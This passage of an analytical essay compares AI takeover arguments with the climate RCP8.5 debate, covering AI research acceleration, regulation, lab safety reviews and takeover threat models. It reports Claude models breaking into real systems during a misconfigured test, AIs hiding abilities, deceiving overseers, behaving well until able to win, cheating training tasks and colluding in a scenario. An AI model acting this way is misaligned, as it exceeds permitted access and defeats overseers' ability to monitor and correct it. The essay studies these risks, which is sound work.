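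METR also looked for acceleration inside a company, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. Anthropic largely redacted the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, to avoid helping competitors. The main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for this estimate, which falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with "around twice as quickly", without the range.

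The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests a less alarming explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method later than OpenAI did. Each company's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. METR's 80% estimate contradicts this explanation, but METR's reasons for it are redacted, so outsiders can't settle the question.

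It matters because a one-off step and a feedback loop have very different consequences. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the loop would involve. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

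speed of finding methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the second term stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

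That sentence is a conditional projection, and the parent in Pielke's story extrapolated from a growth spurt in much the same way. Davidson (2026) is more restrained in *Updates from METR report*. He now strongly expects AI research to be automated sooner, but has moved only moderately towards expecting a runaway acceleration afterwards, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress.

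Even if the sceptics are right both that OpenAI was catching up and that Anthropic's speed-up was a single step, AI has improved at least as fast as Cotra's main view in 2022 implied. RCP8.5 assumed coal use would grow fivefold, but it levelled off, whereas the equivalent driver in the AI arguments has grown at least as fast as assumed.

Cotra's assumption that one training method scales far has also held up well. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. But one of her simplifications has failed. In her scenario, Magma releases its model while research is moving at about its normal speed, whereas AI already seems to be speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The speedup leaves less time before very powerful systems arrive but also gives people more experience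 with weaker ones, so its overall effect on the risk is hard to judge.

### Pauses and races

Cotra's racing assumption was that no company would pause before its systems could defeat all of humanity. In April 2026 Anthropic did restrict a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it made a model of the same class generally available, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

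Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after models misbehaved in a series of incidents.

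These holds were short, and the race continued during them. By 18 November, Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies are trying to go even faster and that competition pushes all of them to spend too little on safety.

Industry leaders have started to discuss a slower pace. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Pachocki's proposal that each company promise not to cross a given level of loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply but saw drawbacks. A limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment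 problems, and companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. In early December this was still a proposal.

So far events look more like Karnofsky's story, with its many warnings and weak responses, than Cotra's. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Karnofsky imagined a campaign much like it. But in his story the companies celebrate as incidents become rarer, while some real companies have published their incidents and asked for common limits.

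Strictly speaking, nobody has tested the racing assumption yet, because it concerns the moment when a system could overpower humanity. Anthropic's willingness to delay a product for two months is little evidence of what it would do then. The June order is better evidence, since it shows that a government can take a model off the market. But it covered one American company for 19 days, so we can't infer much from it about whether several countries could stop together.

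### What a current-policies baseline now contains

When Cotra wrote in 2022, a current-policies baseline for the risk of AI takeover would have included almost no policies. The next table lists the main American and European measures as of early December 2026. The details of the state laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and those of the accord come from *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

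| Measure | What it asks of leading developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
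| EU AI Act | assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, report serious incidents | under the 2024 text, duties from August 2025 and fines from August 2026 |
| US pre-release testing | give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | officially voluntary; in practice a licensing system, according to Lawfare's analysis |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, oversight by an independent board committee | six companies signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary |
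| Company safety frameworks | whatever each company has written into its own | the company can revise them |

The accord in the table does not belong in the baseline. The Medium climate scenario left out pledges with no legislation behind them, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding while saying that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, but they start within a month, so the baseline should include them.

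The three state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. A developer could publish its framework, report every incident on time and still build a system it can't control. The laws do help other people notice such a problem, which could lead to a stronger response later, but a current-policies baseline excludes that response.

Company frameworks are hard to include in a "current policy" baseline because they change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its framework's recent changes. The framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when its models are improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently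 meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecaster who holds "current policy" fixed therefore has to say which version of a framework they mean and who decides whether a company has met its thresholds.

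### Whether safety effort is still naive

The leading AI companies no longer fit Cotra's description of "naive" companies, which pay little special attention to the danger of a takeover. About 60 pages of Anthropic's August report cover models that might pursue their own goals in high-stakes settings, including the chance that a model may be hiding its abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all volunteered for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies.

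Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which staff found only while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This is far more than a naive developer would do, but the original mistake was basic, and Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search only because of an outside request.

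Cotra's own recent judgement falls somewhere in between. She writes that no company makes public safety claims covering all the important questions about loss of control. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them. The label "naive" is therefore out of date for the leading companies, but nobody can show that their current safety efforts are enough. This evidence is of very little use for judging less careful developers, which Cotra expected to lead in a race.

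### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic stated in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the company had previously said "very low". METR published its review of the August claim on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July had been low. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the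 public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deeper access that METR later had for its study of research speed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

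METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because other evidence showed that the model couldn't automate research. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

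Low risk in July 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the response is working. If the models were safe mainly because they were weak, each improvement makes them less safe, and they are improving quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after the date the review covers. Four years without a catastrophe does not show that current policies are adequate, because the policies may not be the reason none occurred.

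In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be trusted to judge Anthropic because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. If these problems have biased the review, the bias probably favours Anthropic. That would be a reason to doubt METR's agreement that the risk was low, but little reason to doubt its complaints about the evidence.

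### Input by input

Yudkowsky and Soares hold knowledge of AI fixed and leave policy open, so the comparison also needs to check whether that knowledge has changed. Kaplan says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is a kind of understanding. But Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. It would be hard to argue that researchers have moved beyond "anything remotely like the present understanding", though the phrase doesn't specify how much progress that would take.

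In the table, "too pessimistic" means the assumption made the future look more dangerous than the record so far supports, and "too optimistic" means it made the future look less dangerous.

| Input | Assumption | Record up to early December 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | transformative AI plausible within 15 to 30 years (Cotra in 2022) | progress has sped up on most measures | none so far, or too optimistic if faster progress means more danger |
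| Training method | scales to AI that does frontier science by itself (Cotra) | large gains from reinforcement learning; major results in mathematics | none so far; **cannot decide** how much further it scales |
| State of the world | AI research at about normal speed until the dangerous model arrives (Cotra's story) | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast, probably with AI's help | wrong; **cannot decide** the effect on risk |
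| Racing | no company pauses before its systems could defeat humanity (Cotra) | short holds and slowdowns; rapid releases | **cannot decide**, because the assumption concerns a point that no company is known to have reached |
| Response to warnings | many warnings, weak action (Karnofsky) | incidents led to disclosures, slower training and a voluntary accord; development continued | roughly right, perhaps slightly too pessimistic |
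| Safety effort | only basic steps against takeover (Cotra) | leading companies do considerably more | too pessimistic about effort; **cannot decide** whether the effort is enough |
| Law | no meaningful regulation (Yudkowsky and Soares's story) | state laws, the EU AI Act, one forced withdrawal | too pessimistic about activity; **cannot decide** the effect on risk |
| Knowledge | stays remotely like today's (Yudkowsky and Soares) | some progress; no settled way to measure loss-of-control risk | **cannot decide**, because the condition has no threshold |

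## Which parts of the climate criticism apply to AI

Leading AI developers now take more care than some takeover arguments assumed, so a critic could say that those arguments have gone the way of RCP8.5. Nobody appears to have published that case in full. Reconstructed, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Claims that AI takeover is the default outcome assume that people do little or nothing about the risk.
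2. People will respond, and they will do more as the danger becomes visible.
3. Their response will make a takeover much less likely.
4. The people who make these claims offer them as forecasts, or readers take them that way.
5. Therefore the claims overstate the risk, as RCP8.5 overstated future warming.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. It also depends on the claims being roughly right about a world without a response, because an author who underestimated the danger in that world could still make an accurate forecast by accident.

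### Emissions, sensitivity and damage

The chain from emissions to warming to damage, which Ord also uses, has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Climate | AI | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| emissions | how fast AI's capabilities grow | investment, research, regulation |
| the climate's sensitivity | how hard it is to make a very capable system safe | new evidence about the problem, or research that solves part of it |
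| damage | how bad a failure would be | defences, and whether people can recover |

Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly separates three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

The critics of RCP8.5 argued about emissions, using evidence about how much coal people would burn and what governments were doing about it. None of that evidence concerned how strongly the climate reacts to a tonne of carbon dioxide, which other researchers studied separately. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the IPCC thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of more. It has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C because scientists understand the climate's feedbacks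 better.

With AI too, if someone expects a takeover because developers will be careless, evidence of care counts directly against the claim. But if they expect one because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the intended goals, new laws and bigger safety teams don't refute the claim, although they might lead to research that does. Similarly, hiring an engineer to check a bridge's drawings doesn't show that anyone knows how to build on the soil beneath it.

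AI differs from climate in two ways, which favour different sides of the dispute. First, RCP8.5 lost credibility largely because the expected coal boom never came, whereas AI capabilities have grown at least as fast as assumed in the takeover arguments. So far, only the part of the criticism that concerns the response applies to AI. Second, people can make alignment easier by solving parts of it, whereas no policy can change how sensitive the climate is. A response to AI risk can therefore either slow the growth of capabilities or make capable systems safer.

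The difficulty of alignment can also change for reasons unrelated to safety policy. Ord points out that the leading systems of about 2019 were game-playing agents with no information about human values, and it was unclear how anyone would teach them. Developers have since trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing. In his view, the challenge has moved from giving AI enough information about ethics to making it care about ethics.

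### What the claims leave out

The premise that default claims assume little response is true of Cotra and Karnofsky, in whose stories companies take only basic precautions or ignore warnings. But Barnett and Scher expect a lot of government action and still rate the danger as high.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's overall case, falls somewhere in between. It gives three reasons to expect a superintelligence to have the wrong goals: developers grow AI systems through training and don't design their inner workings, current methods are poor at instilling goals reliably, and AI companies and researchers are "not approaching this problem in an effective and serious way". Only the third reason is about inattention, so the other two would still apply if every company took the problem seriously.

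MIRI also states which policy response its baseline excludes. It calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt development, and its research leaders put the chance at upward of 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". A future with state laws, incident reports and larger safety teams still fits that baseline, because none of these halts development. Critics who cite such measures therefore show only that some AI policy exists, which MIRI has not denied.

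The 90% is still easy to misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a one in three chance of halting development in time, and that a halt would remove the danger completely. The forecast chance of extinction is then 60%, and a newspaper that reported it as 90% would overstate it by half. The climate criticism applies fully to that newspaper, but not to someone who has thought about how governments might respond and expects the response to fail. That person may be too pessimistic about politics, as Yudkowsky's critics think he is, but hasn't mistaken a baseline for a forecast.

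### Why people might respond well

Rohin Shah made one of the clearest cases for expecting a good response in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the 2019 interview that produced his 90% estimate. He argued that AI would develop gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones. He expected researchers to then fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. He gave the example of fairness, which drew a great deal of research once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, although companies kept using the systems in the meantime. He also thought an AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught one deceiving people earlier, when less was at stake.

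Shah now leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself, not for Google, he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and released in June 2026, that he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment is the default outcome. He does think the arguments make it plausible, which is why he works on the problem. Wiblin, who interviewed him, sums up his view as "plausible but unlikely".

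Part of Shah's reasoning depends on how people respond, because he expects them to see many of the problems in advance and act on them. Another part concerns how hard the problem is, and it would hold even if nobody responded. Cotra had argued that companies might accidentally train an AI to deceive them, and Shah agrees that this could easily happen. He points out, however, that companies will train AI on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, not a year. Such a system should learn to cheat its way to a good score by the end of the task, whereas taking over the world only makes sense for a system with much longer-term goals. Shah knows of no argument that rules out short-term cheating growing into long-term scheming, but he doesn't think it is the natural prediction.

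Shah's argument is a good answer to the claim that takeover is the default, but it depends on how companies train their models, and companies want AI that can handle longer projects. If training tasks got longer as quickly as the tasks AI can complete, which is roughly tenfold a year on METR's recent trend, a one-week training task would become a one-year task in under two years. METR measures a task by the time a skilled person would need, and an AI may need far less, so METR's task lengths are not quite comparable to the lengths of training tasks, but Shah's limit could still change.

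The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general account of why people respond in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that an organisation lets a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable on less important ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its maker would have to redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside their own systems, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

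Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect companies to behave well unprompted. Steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and early aviation companies all competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost of their accidents. The self-driving car industry did better from the start. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

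In all of these cases people could see the harm and tell who had caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case where they could not, and where regulators were slow. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects that armies are central to any arms race. It predicts that governments will hold back from controlling civilian AI companies because the military depends on those companies.

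A visible disaster doesn't guarantee a strong response either. After Covid, many biosecurity experts expected governments to overspend on pandemic defence for a few years and then lose interest. According to Ord, governments never overspent, and spending was disappointingly weak in Britain and worse in the United States. But scientists developed several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected the first to take at least two. People were much better at fighting the current emergency than at preparing for the next one. This gives some reason to expect that people will respond well to AI failures they can survive and fix, but will prepare poorly for any they would have to prevent in advance.

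The premise that people will respond therefore looks sound. Their response is less certain to keep pace with the danger, because that depends on their getting warnings they can understand.

### Warnings that mislead

MIRI gives two reasons why they might not. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks dangerous, they may teach it to hide that reasoning. And the first systems to try deceiving their developers will be bad at it, so observers may conclude that the behaviour is harmless. This partly answers Shah's point from 2019, because people might catch an AI deceiving them early on, as he expected, but wrongly dismiss the danger.

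Shah accepts a version of this worry. Some day AI systems will become strong enough to take over, and a system that knew how strong it needed to be might behave perfectly until it reached that point. Safety methods have to work both before and after that point. He also says that good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence, because they can't yet do the things that worried him.

An AI system might behave differently when it is being observed, whereas measuring a glacier doesn't change how fast it melts. Each decade of rising temperatures made the climate problem clearer, but a few years of good behavior from AI systems could mean either that they are safe or that they are waiting for an opportunity to cause harm.

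Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that AI developers have an advantage over glaciologists because they can inspect the inside of the system they are studying. They concede that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on how much developers invest in understanding it. Tools that could reliably show a model's goals would make MIRI's argument much weaker.

### A single try

Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that even if people respond in good faith, this may not be enough, because humanity gets one attempt at a superintelligence (the "ASI" of the title). Any method for surviving an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AI that couldn't. The two will differ in many ways. One is that the weaker system, if it reasons correctly, will predict that it would lose, so its good behavior can't show whether a system that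 could win would also behave well.

His main examples are space probes. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel vapours had leaked and built up over eleven months of weightlessness, which no ground test had reproduced. The engineers of an earlier probe, the Viking 1 lander, could send it new software by radio to correct mistakes. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers never regained contact, so they couldn't send a correction.

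Other researchers accept that there is a first attempt that has to succeed, but deny that this makes failure likely. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of treating "you have to succeed the first time" as if it implied "you can't learn anything beforehand". Joe Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI in an attempted takeover. He adds that people sometimes get very complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which worked because engineers had practised under similar enough conditions.

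Yudkowsky says he never claimed that people can learn nothing in advance, only that too little of what they learn will carry over. Another reader seems right to remark under the essay that this leaves a disagreement about how much carries over, which the essay can't settle. Two lost probes show that careful people can fail, but Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the update that ended its mission. Yudkowsky's better argument is that NASA understood the physics of its probes, while AI developers understand comparatively little of what happens inside their models. The RCP8.5 dispute has no bearing on this argument, which is about how well people understand what they build.

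Having only one try also affects how much a partial response is worth. Warming is roughly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions, so a government that does half of what it should still gets about half of the benefit. With AI, the benefit of a partial response may not be proportional. The table below uses invented numbers to show what happens if a response halves the chance of each separate thing going wrong.

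| Situation | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| ten problems, each with a 50% chance of going wrong; any one is fatal | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| ten problems, each with a 10% chance of going wrong; any one is fatal | 65% | 40% |
| three defences, each with a 50% chance of failing; disaster only if all fail | 12.5% | 1.6% |

The same effort barely reduces the risk in the top row but removes nearly nine tenths of it in the bottom row. Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence resembles the top row. Narayanan and Kapoor describe something more like the bottom row, since they want several layers of protection, many of them outside the AI system, such as better cybersecurity.

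The bottom row assumes that the defences fail independently. The AI Futures Project doubts this, because many of the defences would rely on AI. If alignment is hard enough that every system ends up misaligned, the defender's AI would offer no protection. In the worst ending of the group's scenario, China and the United States each rely on an AI to guard against the other's, and the two systems make a deal. Three defences that always fail together protect no better than one, so the risk in the bottom row would start at 50% and fall only to 25%.

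The AI Futures Project does see value in monitoring and control while AI is close to human level. It thinks they buy time to find something better, and a mediocre control system is part of how humanity survives in its scenario. So the two groups would support much of the same work in the next few years. They disagree about whether that work would be enough later, which depends on how hard the technical problem is. The climate dispute can't provide evidence about that difficulty, and without such evidence the premise that a response will make takeover much less likely remains unproved.

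### Nothing to rank the scenarios against

Researchers could rank RCP8.5 against hundreds of published scenarios, and it came out near the 90th percentile of those without climate policy. Nobody can rank an AI scenario this way, because only a few stories and scenario sets exist, and they use different assumptions and most include no numbers.

Without a large set of published AI scenarios for comparison, a sceptic can't show that Cotra's scenario is extreme for a world with only basic safety measures, and Cotra can't show that it is typical. Such a set would have limited value, because a scenario's percentile among published scenarios isn't its probability, and a hundred AI scenarios by people who had all read the same essays would mainly reflect what those people believed. But it would at least show whether disaster requires several unlucky assumptions at once, as the emissions in RCP8.5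 did, or follows from most combinations of assumptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion from the lack of data, that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They say a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, where more observation won't remove much of the uncertainty.

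The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction does not hold. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The project also recalls the early weeks of Covid, when some people dismissed the possibility of a pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions, and so treated uncertainty as a reason to act as if they were safe.

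The reply is persuasive about what to do, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probability estimates are weak. Their own asteroid example supports acting under uncertainty, since a 2% chance of impact was high enough that astronomers kept measuring the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor do want transparency rules, whistleblower protections and more research on AI risks, and the AI Futures Project wants much the same.

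### Deciding whether to act

A no-policy baseline can be the right starting point for a decision even if it is a poor forecast. In the invented example from the section on estimates, the risk of takeover was 40% with no response and 5% with a strong one, and the overall forecast was 16%. If the world's governments were deciding whether to respond at all, they should compare 40% with 5%, because the 16% already factors in the chance that they will respond.

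A baseline should leave out the response of whoever is making the decision. A single foundation should leave out only its own efforts, since other people will probably act anyway. When the decision-maker is everybody, the result is a no-policy baseline. MIRI is addressing governments, so it makes sense to tell them what it expects if they don't act.

Choosing the most frightening no-policy future as a baseline is still unjustified. RCP8.5 was a poor guide even for deciding whether to have a climate policy, because a typical world without one would have been cooler than RCP8.5 projected. For AI, nobody knows what a typical future without a response would look like.

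### Taking the response for granted

The opposite mistake is to assume that people will deal with the danger and then conclude that nobody needs to. In 2008, Pielke and his colleagues similarly criticized climate scenarios for relying on economies to move away from carbon by themselves.

A forecast that assumes a response can prevent that response. Suppose again that the risk is 40% without a strong government response and 5% with one, and that governments respond strongly only when the published forecast is above 10%. If a forecaster expects a strong response and publishes 5%, governments don't respond strongly, and the real risk is 40%. If a more worried forecaster publishes 40%, they do, and the real risk is 5%. Either forecast becomes wrong once governments believe it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both figures and stating the condition for each.

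Real governments don't follow a rule that simple, but the optimists' arguments do depend on responses that might not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call early testing a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology. The AI Futures Project responds with the example of the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "Mecha-Hitler" after its makers told it to avoid political correctness. A basic test should have caught that. The episode shows that a product can reach a huge audience before it has passed the tests Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, but it doesn't refute their argument, because the stakes were low and companies can fix failures like this afterwards.

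Shah's own remarks give reason not to treat a promised response as certain. He told 80,000 Hours that a company can get out of a public safety commitment whenever it wants. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework used the word "commit" freely, and later versions mostly dropped it. Shah approves of the change because the best safety measures keep changing. A few years ago, for example, many researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to training data so that AI could help with the research. Now they would rather filter it out, partly because a misaligned model could use it to evade safeguards. Shah would put more trust in outside evaluators with good access to the companies than in public commitments.

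In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a transcript of the same interview, he also says that his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead and doesn't try to foresee every problem that AI might cause. That is reasonable for a research team in a field that changes so quickly. But anyone who counts on developers to solve the problems of superintelligence is partly counting on work that nobody has planned yet, and if progress is fast, there may be little time left to plan it.
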